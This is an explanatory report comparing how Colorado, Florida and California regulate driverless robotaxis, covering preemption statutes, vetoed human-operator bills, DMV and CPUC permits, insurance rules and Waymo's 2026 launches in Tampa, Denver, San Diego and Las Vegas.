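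The better defense is that other safeguards apply without a dedicated agency. The federal road-safety regulator can order a recall, injured people can sue, and the PUC regulates the company as a carrier. A PUC spokeswoman told the Denver Post that the commission would step in once Waymo began carrying passengers, according to Hoodline's *Snow Or No, Waymo Robotaxis Set To Invade Denver Streets* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the Post's report. But the preemption clause also binds the PUC, so while it can ask about insurance and the car's condition, it can't hold the software to a higher driving standard than the law sets for a person.

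Hoodline also wrote that state and local officials would not approve full commercial service until they had seen how the cars handled ice and snow. Section 42-4-242 gives no official the power to withhold approval for driving on that basis, and Waymo opened to the public on 1 September, before Denver's winter.

### Two vetoed bills about heavy trucks

The legislature twice passed bills to narrow the 2017 law, and Polis vetoed both. The bills dealt with heavy commercial vehicles and exempted light-duty ones, so neither would have required a person behind the wheel of a robotaxi.

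The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 25-1122* (2025) would have required someone with a commercial driver's license to be inside any commercial motor vehicle that an automated system was driving. That person would have had to monitor the driving, intervene if necessary, and sit in the driver's seat if the truck carried hazardous materials. The penalty would have been $1,000 for a first violation and $2,000 for a second, doubling after that, compared with Colorado's default of $15 for a traffic infraction.

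The House passed the bill by 55 votes to 9 and the Senate by 27 to 8. Its House sponsor, Democrat Sheila Lieder, cited job security and road safety in the Washington Examiner's *Rep. Lieder*. The Teamsters and a railroad union supported the bill. The railroad union's state legislative director told senators that driverless trucks would give trucking companies an unfair advantage over the railroads.

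Polis vetoed the bill on 29 May 2025, writing that it could hold back technology that might make roads safer. He also argued that no other state required a licensed driver in autonomous commercial vehicles, so the bill would have amounted to the first state prohibition on testing and operating them. Calling the bill a prohibition is mostly fair, because a truck that must carry a licensed driver saves its owner little in wages, but that doesn't show that the driver would have made the truck less safe.

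Lieder and Republican Chris Richardson then proposed a more cautious version in the Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1286* (2026). It applied only to commercial vehicles rated at 26,001 pounds or more. The person had to be in the cab and ready to intervene, and fines again started at $1,000. The bill exempted the crash-cushion trucks that follow road crews, which CDOT already used without drivers. It would have expired on 1 September 2031, after a State Patrol report on whether the rule had affected safety.

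The expiry date and the report seem meant to answer the objection that a ban would freeze the technology, but they did not persuade opponents. The Reason Foundation's *Colorado House Bill 26-1286 would effectively ban driverless commercial trucks* (2026), testimony from a libertarian think tank, repeated the complaint Polis made in 2025. Both chambers passed the bill, but Polis vetoed it too, saying it would have kept Colorado from "being on the cutting edge of innovation", according to Axios' *Colorado Gov. Jared Polis vetoes bills to regulate tech industry* (2026).

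The bills matter to Waymo mainly as a sign of how the legislature might vote on robotaxis. Large majorities in both chambers supported adding the first exception to section 42-4-242, and the governor who stopped the bills has had his last session because of term limits. *Colorado lawmakers seek new rules for driverless cars* (Doerfler, 2026) reports that lawmakers are already looking at driverless cars for 2027.

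### What the 2026 passenger-transport laws change

Two bills that did become law in 2026 changed the PUC's rules for carrying passengers, and legislators wrote both with human drivers in mind.

House Bill 26-1326 extended the PUC's existence until 1 September 2033, according to *Transportation and Motor Vehicles*, a summary by legislative staff (O'Connor, 2026). Colorado law sets end dates for many agencies, and the PUC's functions would otherwise have expired on 1 September 2026, the day Waymo opened in Denver.

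Much of the rest of its transportation part concerns drivers. Some ride-hailing companies must use technology such as facial recognition to catch people who drive under someone else's account, and background checks now cover all drivers for contract carriers and for common carriers other than taxis. These requirements do not affect driverless cars. The emphasis on drivers follows the *2025 Sunset Review* (2025) by COPRRR, the state's regulatory-reform office, which examined the PUC before the renewal. None of the review's 23 main recommendations was about driverless cars.

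Three other parts of the law could affect a robotaxi company, depending on its permit. The law creates one vehicle inspection standard for limited regulation carriers and large market taxis. It changes how people can take legal action when a motor carrier's failure to follow the rules injures them. It also orders the PUC to study how the state regulates contract and common carriers. The review proposed that this study look at market entry and finish by January 2028. The study doesn't cover limousine or large market taxi permits, which may be the categories that suit robotaxis best.

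House Bill 26-1424 requires transportation network companies to check, train and monitor their drivers, and to investigate a driver within seven business days of a rider's complaint or face penalties (Kramar, 2026, *New Colorado rideshare safety provisions go into effect this month*). Willford had pursued the issue since reporting a sexual assault by a Lyft driver. Polis vetoed Willford's first bill in 2025 after Uber threatened to leave the state (KSUT, 2026, *Colorado lawmaker trying again for rideshare safety policy after original bill vetoed*).

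The new rules don't apply to a company that runs its own driverless cars, because it is not a transportation network company. Removing the driver also removes the danger that prompted the rules, although Willford has said that driverless cars are not the solution. The rules would be harder to apply if Waymo offered its Denver cars through Uber's app, as it has in Austin and Atlanta. Uber would still be a transportation network company because of its human drivers, but it would have no driver to investigate after a complaint about a Waymo ride.

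## Florida from 2012 to 2026: driverless cars and robotaxi networks allowed by statute

House Bill 311, which the Florida legislature passed in 2019, lets a fully autonomous car drive with nobody inside and lets a company carry paying passengers in it. Florida does not require a robotaxi company to submit a certification packet, as Nevada's DMV does, or to get a passenger permit like the one Colorado's PUC issues. The state began in 2012 with stricter rules, which it had dropped by 2019.

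### From supervised tests to House Bill 311

Florida's 2012 act was one of the first state laws on autonomous vehicles, according to Dahdah's *An Attempt To Control What Controls Itself*, a survey of the state's legislation. Its testing section let a manufacturer's employees, contractors and other designated people test cars on public roads only with a human operator present, according to Justia's *Operation of vehicles equipped with autonomous technology on roads for testing purposes* (2012). Testers also needed $5 million of insurance, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips' *Florida Law Creates Opportunity for AVs in the Sunshine State*. Nevada still requires that amount for testing. By 2014, research organizations associated with accredited educational institutions could also run tests, according to Justia's 2014 edition of the section.

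The vehicle rules in the 2015 edition of the Florida Statutes also implied that someone was supervising the car, since they required a means of switching the autonomous technology on and off within easy reach of the operator.

The legislature loosened these rules in 2016. The vehicle section no longer mentioned the switch, but it required a car to alert its operator to a failure and be able to stop completely if the operator didn't take over, according to the Florida House's copy of the amended text. Section 316.85, in Justia's *Autonomous vehicles; operation* (2016), let anyone with a valid driver's license operate an autonomous vehicle on Florida's roads. Whoever engaged the technology counted as the operator, even from outside the car.

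A company could arguably have sent out an empty car on those terms, as long as a licensed employee had switched it on. That employee would then have been the car's legal operator, even from miles away. One person who started a fleet of cars each morning could have become the legal operator of all of them.

House Bill 725 of 2017 would have addressed this by treating the technology as the operator and deeming it to hold a valid license. It died in a House committee that May, according to the Florida Senate's *CS/HB 725* (2017). Two years later, House Bill 311 simply dropped the license requirement for fully autonomous vehicles.

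Jason Fischer, a Jacksonville Republican, sponsored the bill. The Florida House passed it 110 to 0 and the Senate passed it 37 to 0. The *House of Representatives Staff Analysis* (2019) lists a single vote against it in three House committees. The governor signed the bill on 13 June 2019, and it took effect on 1 July.

Much of House Bill 311 adjusts older laws that assume a car has a driver. Florida requires a driver who leaves a car unattended to stop the engine, lock the ignition and remove the key. A robotaxi waiting empty for its next passenger would have trouble complying, so the bill exempted fully autonomous vehicles from this rule while their driving systems are engaged. It also exempted them from the chapter on driver's licenses and changed the rules that apply after a crash, when there may be no driver to give a name or help the injured.

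### What the car must be able to do

Section 316.85 now lets a fully autonomous vehicle operate "regardless of whether a human operator is physically present in the vehicle" (Florida Senate, *Autonomous vehicles; operation; compliance with traffic and motor vehicle laws; testing*, 2023). The automated driving system counts as the operator whenever it is engaged. Syfert's *Florida Statute 316.85* (2025), a law firm's copy of the 2025 edition, has the same wording.

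A vehicle is fully autonomous in Florida if its system is "designed to function without a human operator". This definition depends on what the company designed the car to do, which the company knows best and state officials don't have to confirm.

The requirements for the car are in section 319.145, which the Florida House of Representatives' *HB 1469* (2026), a bill to amend it, reprints. A fully autonomous vehicle registered in Florida must meet three of them:

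- It must have the federal certification label, where federal law requires one, including a reference to any exemption.
- It must be capable of operating in compliance with Florida's traffic and motor vehicle laws.
- It must be able to reach a minimal risk condition if its driving system fails and can no longer do all of the driving.

Florida therefore requires more of an empty car, on paper, than either of the other two states. Of the minimal risk condition and the ability to obey traffic law, Nevada's chapter requires only the first and Colorado's section only the second. In practice the difference is small because a company in Florida doesn't have to certify to the state that its cars meet these requirements before it starts driving. In Nevada, someone at the company has to sign under penalty of perjury when it applies to test.

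Florida's definition of a minimal risk condition gives the example of a car that comes to a complete stop and turns on its hazard lights. Like Nevada's, it doesn't specify where the car should stop. A robotaxi that failed and stopped in the middle lane of a bridge across Tampa Bay would fit the example if it turned on its hazard lights.

Under the traffic-law requirement, the car must be capable of legal operation "regardless of whether" its driving system is engaged. Waymo's cars have steering wheels and pedals, so a person can drive them legally with the system off. Zoox's robotaxi has neither, so on a strict reading it might not meet this condition. It probably does, because a car that can't move without its system can't break traffic law without it, but the section doesn't state this.

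House Bill 311 also covers teleoperation, the statute's term for driving or supervising a car remotely. The remote operator must be physically in the United States and hold a US driver's license. This rule seems to matter mostly for remotely driven cars, because a robotaxi that drives itself doesn't need the provision to run empty. But the definition includes equipment that lets a remote person "supervise or perform aspects of" the driving, and it is less clear whether that covers staff who only advise a robotaxi when it gets stuck.

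### Carrying passengers without a robotaxi permit

Florida law classifies a robotaxi service as an on-demand autonomous vehicle network. The 2019 act defines it as a passenger network that uses an app or other digital means to connect people to fully autonomous vehicles, "exclusively or in addition to other vehicles". The definition includes transportation for hire and for compensation, but isn't limited to them.

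Under this wording, a Florida service is a network whether or not it charges, which avoids Nevada's uncertainty over free rides. The wording also avoids Colorado's problem of having to fit a company without drivers into a ride-hailing category. A Florida network can mix driverless cars with ordinary ones, so a company like Uber could offer both in the same app.

Under section 316.85(4), a robotaxi network "shall operate" under the state laws for transportation network companies such as Uber and Lyft, which are mainly in section 627.748. The legislature excluded any provision of section 627.748 that "reasonably applies only to a human driver", without listing which ones. The exclusion clearly covers a background check on the driver. Rules that concern both the driver and the vehicle could be harder to classify, and the company has to make the initial decision about which ones still apply.

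None of the three sections on autonomous vehicles (316.85, 319.145 and 627.749) requires a company to get a permit or certificate, or to notify the state, before it drives without a human or charges fares. Sections 316.85 and 319.145 also don't direct any agency to write rules for fully autonomous cars. Waymo had to register and insure its Tampa cars and follow the ride-hailing rules, but it didn't need state approval for its driving system or a separate license as a robotaxi company.

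Insurance is the most concrete condition. Section 627.749 requires primary liability coverage of at least $1 million for death, injury and property damage, according to FindLaw's *Autonomous vehicles; insurance requirements* (2025). It also requires personal injury protection, Florida's no-fault coverage, at the state's usual minimum, and coverage against uninsured and underinsured motorists. The car's owner or the network may carry the coverage, or they may split it.

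Florida requires $1 million in liability insurance during rides and also while the car is driving itself and logged on to the network, waiting for a request. Nevada requires $1.5 million, but only once the company has accepted a ride request.

Different insurance rules apply to a car that is not logged on to a robotaxi network. House Bill 311 originally required $1 million of insurance for fully autonomous vehicles in personal use too, but that requirement expired on 1 January 2024. A robotaxi company that tests empty cars before connecting them to an app may therefore need only the insurance that Florida requires for similar vehicles with drivers.

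### Tampa's streets, airport and seaport

Section 316.85(6) bars local governments from imposing "any tax, fee, for-hire vehicle requirement, or other requirement" on autonomous vehicles, their driving systems or the people who operate them. Tampa can't make Waymo apply for a taxi permit, cap its fleet or charge it for each ride.

The subsection does not limit the ban to taxes and fees that apply only to driverless vehicles, but the House staff analysis describes it as leaving in place those that also apply to ordinary vehicles. That is the natural reading, since few legislators can have meant to exempt robotaxis from parking charges. Colorado's clause is clearer on this point because it bars only standards that differ from those for human drivers.

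Under a narrow exception, airports and seaports may charge reasonable fees for the use of their facilities, consistent with what they charge companies that provide similar services, and may choose where cars wait and pick people up. For example, Tampa International Airport could charge Waymo a pickup fee in line with the one for Uber and Lyft and send Waymo's cars to a particular curb, but it could not easily justify a surcharge for having no driver.

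Nevada lets its airports require a permit and set other conditions, while Florida's exception mentions only fees and locations. If Tampa's airport refused to admit robotaxis, Waymo could argue that the refusal was one of the "other requirements" that the subsection forbids. The airport could reply that any company needs its agreement to do business on its property. The statute doesn't clearly settle this.

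### Speed and uniformity against a check before launch

Supporters of House Bill 311 expected it to attract companies. Florida Politics wrote that Fischer's bill would "jumpstart" the state's autonomous vehicle sector, and House staff wrote that it could stimulate private investment and encourage research, testing and deployment. The statute gives the legislature's other main reason, which was to provide uniform laws throughout the state. Uniform laws are useful around Tampa Bay, where a short trip can cross city or county lines.

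The evidence that the law brought robotaxis sooner is mixed. Waymo opened to the public in Miami in January 2026, according to a news report cited in the Florida Senate's *Bill Analysis and Fiscal Impact Statement* (2026). That was six and a half years after House Bill 311 took effect, so permission alone was not enough. Public rides in Tampa and San Diego both began in September 2026, although California required approvals from two agencies. Florida's advantage may lie more in certainty, since Waymo had no filing in Tampa that anyone could protest. In San Diego, a transit agency could protest Waymo's filing, and CPUC staff had to answer the protest before the launch.

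The objection to Florida's law is that nobody in government examines the driving system before it is used on public roads. The complaint Kevin Bommer of the Colorado Municipal League made about Colorado's law applies more to Florida, because Colorado's Public Utilities Commission must at least approve the company as a passenger carrier. A Florida company that wrongly believes its cars can obey traffic law may learn otherwise only from crashes, tickets, a lawsuit or a federal recall.

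Defenders can fairly reply that Nevada's paperwork doesn't test the software either. But the comparison with California still holds, because the DMV there must find that the cars pose no unreasonable risk.

### Bills that would have changed the rules

Several Florida legislators have tried to bring back human operators in autonomous vehicles. In 2024 Senator Torres proposed a bill that would have required a licensed human operator in heavy autonomous vehicles used for certain purposes, and required the vehicles' manufacturers to report to the Department of Highway Safety and Motor Vehicles. The bill died in committee that March, according to the Florida Senate's *SB 1580* (2024).

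House Bill 1469, which Representative Nixon filed in January 2026, would have barred autonomous vehicles from carrying passengers or goods for hire unless a licensed human was on board to monitor the car and take control if necessary. The rule would have taken effect on 1 July 2026, a week before Waymo's announcement about Tampa, and would have ended Waymo's driverless rides in Miami. The bill died in its first subcommittee on 13 March, according to the Florida Senate's *HB 1469* (2026).

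Senator Davis proposed a narrower rule in the Florida Senate's *SB 1258* (2026), which would have required a human operator for autonomous deliveries to homes and businesses. The bill called for a state report on crashes, disengagements (when the driving system stops driving) and transportation jobs. The highway safety department would then have recommended whether to keep, change or remove the operator requirement. This bill also died in the Senate's transportation committee.

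Neither of the 2026 bills would have required an agency to test a driving system before launch. Nixon's would have relied on the person in the car to catch the system's mistakes, which would remove most of the reason to run a robotaxi. Davis's report would at least have given the legislature some evidence, though only about deliveries.

Other bills would have helped the industry. Senator Leek's Senate Bill 1616, which died in the judiciary committee, would have limited the liability of companies that make or develop "advanced driving systems", with exceptions. Florida does little checking before driverless cars go on the road, so lawsuits are one of the main ways to hold a company to account there, and the bill would have weakened them.

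A large transportation bill, Senate Bill 1220, came closer to passing. The February 2026 version would have made it a third-degree felony to deliberately do more than $200 of damage to an autonomous vehicle, compared with the usual property threshold of $1,000. Shooting or throwing deadly objects at a vehicle is already a second-degree felony if the vehicle is occupied or in use, and the bill would have extended this to autonomous vehicles with nobody inside. The two chambers passed different versions but didn't agree on a final text, and the bill died on 13 March, according to the Florida Senate's *CS/CS/CS/SB 1220* (2026).

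None of the bills in the Senate transportation committee's *2026 Summary of Legislation Passed* changed who may run a driverless car or carry passengers in one. Rohrer and Goñi-Lessan (2026) reported in *Florida lawmakers say they want to tackle affordability, AI reform* that the legislature began a new term on 17 November 2026 and that its leaders promised to work on AI reform. Anyone who wants to require a human operator will have to file a new bill.

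## California from 2012 to 2026: separate permits from two agencies

Of the four states, only California has an agency, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), that judges before launch whether a driverless car is safe enough. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) separately reviews the company's plan for protecting passengers.

California's legislature gave the DMV authority over autonomous vehicles in 2012. The department must adopt the rules it considers necessary for the vehicles to operate safely, according to the summary of existing law in the CPUC's proposed *Track 1A Decision* (2026). In 2017, by contrast, Nevada's legislature barred its DMV from adding requirements.

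Governor Gavin Newsom relied on the 2012 law when he vetoed a 2023 bill against driverless heavy trucks. He argued that the state already had enough authority to regulate them, according to California Insider's *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*. Colorado's governor also cited an existing process to defend his truck vetoes, but Newsom had the better argument because California had an agency that could write the rules.

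### The DMV's three permits

The DMV issues separate permits for testing with a driver, driverless testing and deployment. A company with the first permit may test anywhere in the state with a safety driver in the car. The two driverless permits cover only an approved operational design domain, and the DMV posts the approved places, hours, weather and speeds on its website.

A deployment application must also include the information and certifications that the regulations require. Even when the application is complete, the DMV has considerable discretion, because it decides whether the cars pose an "unreasonable" risk without a fixed limit on crashes per mile.

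Waymo has expanded its domain through amended applications. When it first applied to sell driverless rides, the domain covered San Francisco and part of neighboring San Mateo County. According to the CPUC, the DMV added parts of the Los Angeles area in January 2024 and San José in March 2025. An approval that included San Diego followed in November 2025.

### What changed on 28 April 2026

The California DMV adopted a thorough revision of its regulations on 28 April 2026, according to its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Some provisions took effect that day, and the department planned to phase in the rest over the following months, as Trucking Dive reported.

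The revision introduced phased permits with minimum test mileages, according to S&P Global's *California DMV adopts comprehensive autonomous vehicle rules for light- and heavy-duty fleets*. Light-duty vehicles, including robotaxis, must drive at least 50,000 miles at each stage, according to HSJ Chronicle's *California Approves New Rules for Self-Driving Trucks and Autonomous Vehicles*. Heavy trucks need 500,000 miles in each of two test phases. A robotaxi company with 50 cars, each driving 100 miles a day, would cover 50,000 miles in ten days, so the minimum should not delay a well-funded company much.

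The safety case may be a harder requirement. It is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the vehicle's hardware, software and operations are safe. Covington says the new safety-case rules apply to all manufacturers, not only truck makers.

The DMV can now also limit a company's fleet size, locations, speeds or weather conditions when public safety requires it, according to a copy of the department's release in Sierra Daily News. This lets it deal with one dangerous behavior without stopping the whole service. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Kelety, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its cars there an "imminent hazard".

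Waymo did not get its San Diego approval under these rules, because the DMV had approved the area five months before adopting them.

### The CPUC's pilot and deployment programs

The CPUC regulates robotaxi companies as charter-party carriers, not as ride-hailing companies like Uber. Florida applies its ride-hailing laws to robotaxis, and Colorado leaves the company to find a category that fits. California's charter rules are also designed for ordinary cars, so Zoox, whose robotaxi has no windshield wipers, rear-view mirrors or speedometer, needed exemptions from a 19-point vehicle inspection.

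In 2018 the commission created two pilot programs, one for cars with a safety driver and one for cars without. Companies in either program may not charge fares or put strangers together in a shared ride. On 19 November 2020 the commissioners voted to add two deployment programs that allow fares and shared rides, as Streetsblog California's *Pros and Cons of the California Public Utility Commission Decision* reported. The commission modified this decision, numbered 20-11-046, in May 2021.

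A company can be in several programs at once. By mid-2023 Waymo was in three of the four. In San Francisco it could charge for a ride with a safety driver or give a free ride without one, but it could not charge for a driverless ride.

To do that, it had to join the driverless deployment program. Besides its charter-party and DMV permits, an applicant needs insurance, and it must run at least one representative car on California's roads for 30 days after receiving the DMV's deployment permit. It must also explain how it will tell passengers that the car has no driver and let them accept or decline the ride.

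The CPUC exercises its own judgment mostly in reviewing the Passenger Safety Plan. The commission wanted the plan to be public so that outsiders could comment on it and later compare the company's conduct with its promises. Besides the topics described earlier, such as hostile people and riders with disabilities, the plan must explain how the company handles and stores complaints. A company that offers shared rides must also explain how it will prevent one passenger from assaulting or harassing another.

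Decision 20-11-046 set four goals: protecting passengers, extending the benefits of the technology to everyone (including people with disabilities), improving transportation in poorer communities, and cutting emissions. The commission declined to set targets for these goals. Companies have to report data related to them, but the commission can't reject an application because a company missed one.

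### Advice letters and the 20 days for protests

A company applies for driverless deployment through a "Tier 3" advice letter. Staff review the letter and draft a resolution, and the commissioners vote on it. Later changes that materially affect the safety plan, such as a large new service area, need only a "Tier 2" letter, which staff can approve themselves if the commission's rules already settle the policy questions.

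Anyone may protest either kind of letter within 20 days of its filing, but only on certain grounds. A protester may argue, for example, that the company gave improper notice, that its data contain material errors, or that approval would violate a law or a commission order. A protester may also argue that the request is unjust or unreasonable, unless that would reopen something the commission has already decided. A protest can't be based on policy objections if the company is following the commission's rules.

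Opponents protested three of Waymo's first four advice letters and lost each time. The CPUC's list of filings suggests that a protest doesn't necessarily cause much delay. Staff approved the protested 2024 expansion in Los Angeles in six weeks, but took almost eight weeks to approve the 2025 expansion to San José, which nobody protested.

Several opponents of the Los Angeles expansion then asked the commissioners to review the staff's decision. Staff approvals stay in effect during such a review, so Waymo could sell rides there from 1 March 2024, although the commissioners did not confirm the approval until 20 June.

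### How the commission approved Waymo's paid driverless rides in 2023

Waymo applied for driverless deployment on 12 December 2022, and the CPUC approved the application on 10 August 2023. Its *Resolution TL-19144* (2023) records both sides of the dispute in detail.

San Francisco's transportation agencies and its Mayor's Office of Disability protested, mainly because driverless cars had stopped unexpectedly and blocked traffic. Most of the incidents they documented did not involve Waymo, but they lacked the data to tell whether Waymo's cars drove better or just drove less. They asked the commission to keep the cars out of downtown and off the streets at peak hours, to let the fleet grow only in fixed steps, and to set measures of readiness before approving any driverless expansion.

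Los Angeles's transportation department also wanted performance standards first, and later asked for cities to have the power to issue permits for the cars. The California Transit Association wanted limits on area, hours and fleet size, citing driverless cars that had blocked buses and light-rail trains in San Francisco. Waymo replied that the DMV decides where and when its cars may drive, and that cities could deal with traffic violations through ordinary enforcement. Another 38 organizations and officials, including Mothers Against Drunk Driving and the American Council of the Blind, supported the application.

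The commission found the application complete and the safety plan reasonable, and it set no limits on hours, area or fleet size beyond those in the DMV's permit. It treated San Francisco's filing as a comment because the filing raised policy objections instead of valid grounds for a protest.

The commissioners took the city's worries seriously and called unplanned stops hazardous, especially near the more than 400 light-rail crossings in San Francisco where a car must recognize a sign and judge a train's movements by itself. But Decision 20-11-046 set no performance standard that the commission could measure Waymo against.

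They also disagreed about crash statistics. San Francisco calculated from about 1.9 million miles of driving over six months that Waymo's cars had injury crashes more often than the average human driver. The calculation seems to have relied on two crashes, or about 105 per 100 million miles. One more crash would have raised that rate to about 158, and one fewer would have lowered it to about 53.

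The commission rejected the comparison partly for this reason and partly because the city had compared urban driving with a national average that includes other kinds of road. The two crashes were also weak evidence against Waymo. In one, another car hit a Waymo from behind while the Waymo was waiting at a red arrow. In the other, Waymo said that nothing touched its car. A test driver was present both times.

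This criticism was sound, but it also weakens the commission's own evidence. The resolution cited the absence of injury crashes in Waymo's driverless operations in California as encouraging, although that record was short too. If 1.9 million miles can't establish an injury rate, neither can the 50,000 miles in the DMV's newer rule, though they may expose a car that is plainly not ready.

San Francisco also argued that the state should have reviewed the environmental effects first. The commission replied that it needed data from the service before it could judge those effects. The city then asked for a stay and a rehearing, but the legal challenge did not overturn Waymo's authorization.

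### The permit changes proposed in September 2026

In August 2025 the commission opened a rulemaking on robotaxis, R.25-08-013. On 4 September 2026, Commissioner Matthew Baker proposed a decision that would simplify some permits and add requirements to others.

A company that already carries passengers would not have to repeat the 30 days of driving when it adds a new area. The existing rules don't explicitly require a repeat either, and Waymo did not have to attest to another 30 days when it added Los Angeles. Waymo (2026) had argued that the rule exists to give a new fleet some experience in California, which an established fleet already has. Los Angeles's transportation department wanted a new 30-day period for certain changes, including new types of road such as freeways.

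The DMV's freeway ban two months later makes the Los Angeles proposal look more sensible, although 30 days of driving by one representative car might well not have revealed the problem. A better rule might require more miles on the new type of road.

The proposal would make other changes to permits:

- **Operating areas.** Companies in the driverless pilot and the deployment program with safety drivers would have to publish a map and list their hours, road types, weather and speeds. Paid driverless services already disclose their domains through advice letters.
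- **Airports.** Free driverless pilots could serve airports for the first time, with the airport's written permission. Paid services already may, but they would have to address airport risks in their safety plans.
- **New vehicles.** A paid driverless service would need approval through a Tier 2 letter, with an updated safety plan, before using a new vehicle platform.
- **Exemptions.** Staff could grant some routine exemptions, which would last as long as the company's authorization if the facts stayed the same. Companies would need no exemption for equipment that their cars lack and the law does not require.
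- **Suspended permits.** After the DMV restored a suspended permit, CPUC staff could restore the passenger permit once the company showed that it had fixed the problem.

Several cities and unions wanted a stricter process for restoring suspended permits. San Francisco's transportation agency and airport wanted staff to restore only pilot permits for cars with safety drivers, and only if the suspension was unrelated to safety. Locals of the Service Employees International Union wanted state and local agencies to approve a suspended service before it could return. The proposal would instead let staff refer difficult cases to the commissioners.

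The commission could have voted on the proposal on 8 October at the earliest. According to KQED's *California Lawmakers and Drivers Pressure Regulators to Reign In Autonomous Vehicles*, on 30 October the commission was still "in the process" of adopting new rules, which suggests that it had not yet voted. The proposal has no legal effect unless the commission approves it.

### California beside Nevada, Colorado and Florida

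| | California | Nevada | Colorado | Florida |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review of the car before launch | DMV judges whether the risk is unreasonable | Company certifies its own car to the DMV | None if the system can obey the law | None |
| Review of the passenger service | CPUC reviews the safety plan | Nevada Transportation Authority reviews the application | Public Utilities Commission issues a carrier permit | None |
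| Public protest | Anyone, within 20 days of a CPUC filing | Possible after the authority's public notice | Taxi companies have challenged part of Waymo's permitting | No filing to protest |
| Limits on area | DMV approves each driverless area | Authority says changes to boundaries need its approval | No state approval of driving areas | No state approval of driving areas |
| Power to refuse | DMV on safety; CPUC if the application or plan falls short | Authority if the applicant misses a listed requirement | Commission over the carrier permit, but not over driving | No state permit to refuse |

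California and Nevada each have one agency for the car and another for the passengers, but only California's DMV can refuse a complete application because it isn't satisfied that the car is safe.

The passenger agencies in California and Nevada are more alike. Neither can judge how well the software drives, and neither has to consider whether a city needs more robotaxis. A Las Vegas taxi company that objected over lost income would probably fail, as San Diego's taxi interests did when they made that objection to the CPUC. Colorado's commission must consider public need for some taxi permits, but not for the categories that suit Waymo best.

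If Waymo's cars struggle in a neighborhood of Tampa or San Diego, the company can withdraw them the same day. It needs the DMV's approval to expand beyond its approved area in California, but needs no state permission to add a neighborhood in Florida. The DMV's review therefore matters most when Waymo is overconfident about expanding.

### The case for this scrutiny and Waymo's objections

The power outage in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 is a good reason to examine more than injury figures. It affected nearly a third of the city and left many traffic lights dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that they can go. At about 5 p.m. the cars began sending these requests much faster than usual, and some sat at intersections waiting for an answer. Waymo suspended its ride service about an hour later.

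Waymo told the commission that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that the company's reports classed as needing outside help. In more than 96 percent of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself, so at most 63 ended with someone retrieving the car. Waymo cautioned that the total includes stops for ordinary congestion and other causes unrelated to dark traffic lights.

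Most of these stops would not appear in injury records, but together they worsened congestion on streets that emergency vehicles also needed. San Francisco had warned the commission in 2023 about unplanned stops. The smaller fleet the city wanted would have put fewer cars at dark intersections that evening, but it would also have carried fewer passengers on other days.

The approval process did not prevent the stoppages, even though Waymo's 2023 safety plan covered unplanned stops and the commission found the plan reasonable. The process did let the state demand an explanation. Waymo first claimed that the stoppage figures were confidential, then released them in answer to the commission's questions. CPUC staff later asked about major disruptions before they approved the San Diego plan.

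Waymo said that it had added alerts for sudden increases in requests and a way to mark an area as blacked out, so that its cars ask for less help. It saw no need for new rules about the incident, and it opposed several other requirements under discussion:

- It considered wider disclosure of operating areas unnecessary because the DMV already publishes them.
- It wanted airports, not the commission, to manage robotaxis on their property. Its cars already had permission to serve five California airports, including San Francisco's and San José's.
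- It opposed a fixed deadline for customer support to answer passengers, since staffing needs change as a fleet grows and the cars learn to solve more problems alone.
- It warned that if the commission demanded much more internal detail in safety plans, it might no longer be able to keep its plan public.

The disclosure objection is fairly weak, because publishing a map that the DMV has already posted places little burden on a company. The warning about safety plans deserves more attention, since a longer plan that nobody outside the agency can read could be worse than a shorter public one. Waymo is also right that a customer support deadline might not suit every fleet, and such a deadline would not have fixed the outage, because the delay was in responding to the cars rather than to passengers.

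Waymo's broadest objection is to local control. In its February 2026 reply to San Diego's transit system, it noted that the CPUC had already refused to give cities a veto, which would have created a patchwork of local rules. Such a patchwork is a serious concern for a service whose cars cross city boundaries. But cities have to deal with the blocked streets, and the CPUC's protest rules give them few ways to influence an approval. *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues* (Murga, 2026) reported that San Diego transportation officials were still asking for more local control in November, after the freeway ban and an incident at a trolley station.

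Critics also object to how long California's permits take. *Robotaxis Make Headway in California*, an opinion piece by Steven Greenhut for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, calls the state's permitting "slow-moving and bureaucratic". That description doesn't fit the CPUC's six- and eight-week reviews of Waymo's 2024 and 2025 expansions well, but it better fits San Diego, where almost nine months passed between the DMV's approval and the CPUC's.

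## What Waymo held on 8 July 2026 and the approvals that followed by mid-September

When Waymo announced its expansion, it apparently already had permission to operate without staff behind the wheel in all four cities. It did not yet have permission to charge the public in San Diego or Las Vegas, and possibly not in Denver.

| City | Testing before July 2026 | In hand on 8 July | Still missing on 8 July | First public rides |
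|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tampa | Under way, start date unclear | State law allowed driverless cars and paid rides | Nothing from the state | 1 September |
| Denver | From 3 September 2025 | State law allowed driverless cars | Possibly a carrier permit from the PUC | 1 September |
| San Diego | Under way, start date unclear | DMV approval of 21 November 2025 | CPUC approval of the passenger safety plan, which came on 14 August | 1 September |
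| Las Vegas | Under way, start date unclear | Probably a DMV certificate, type unclear | Nevada Transportation Authority permit, which commissioners approved on 20 August | 15 September |

Only Denver's start is well documented. Government Technology reported that in late 2025 Waymo expected to expand to Las Vegas in 2026 and was preparing to launch in San Diego, but gave no testing dates for either city. Waymo wrote in its September launch post that it had been preparing "for months" in Denver, San Diego and Tampa.

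### Tampa: no approval to wait for

Waymo needed no approval from Florida to open in Tampa, before or after the July announcement. It only had to register and insure its cars and follow the ride-hailing rules that still apply to cars without a driver.

The city had no power to approve or refuse the service either. Tampa's mayor, Jane Castor, welcomed it in Waymo's launch post as an "effective – and exciting – way to get around".

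Outsiders know less about the Tampa service than about the one in San Diego because Waymo did not have to give Florida a map, a fleet size or a starting date. Its California filing includes a map of the approved area and a safety plan that anyone can read.

The first public rides in Tampa began 55 days after the announcement. That wait was not due to a state permit, so Tampa is a useful comparison for the other three cities.

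### Denver: a year of testing and an unidentified permit

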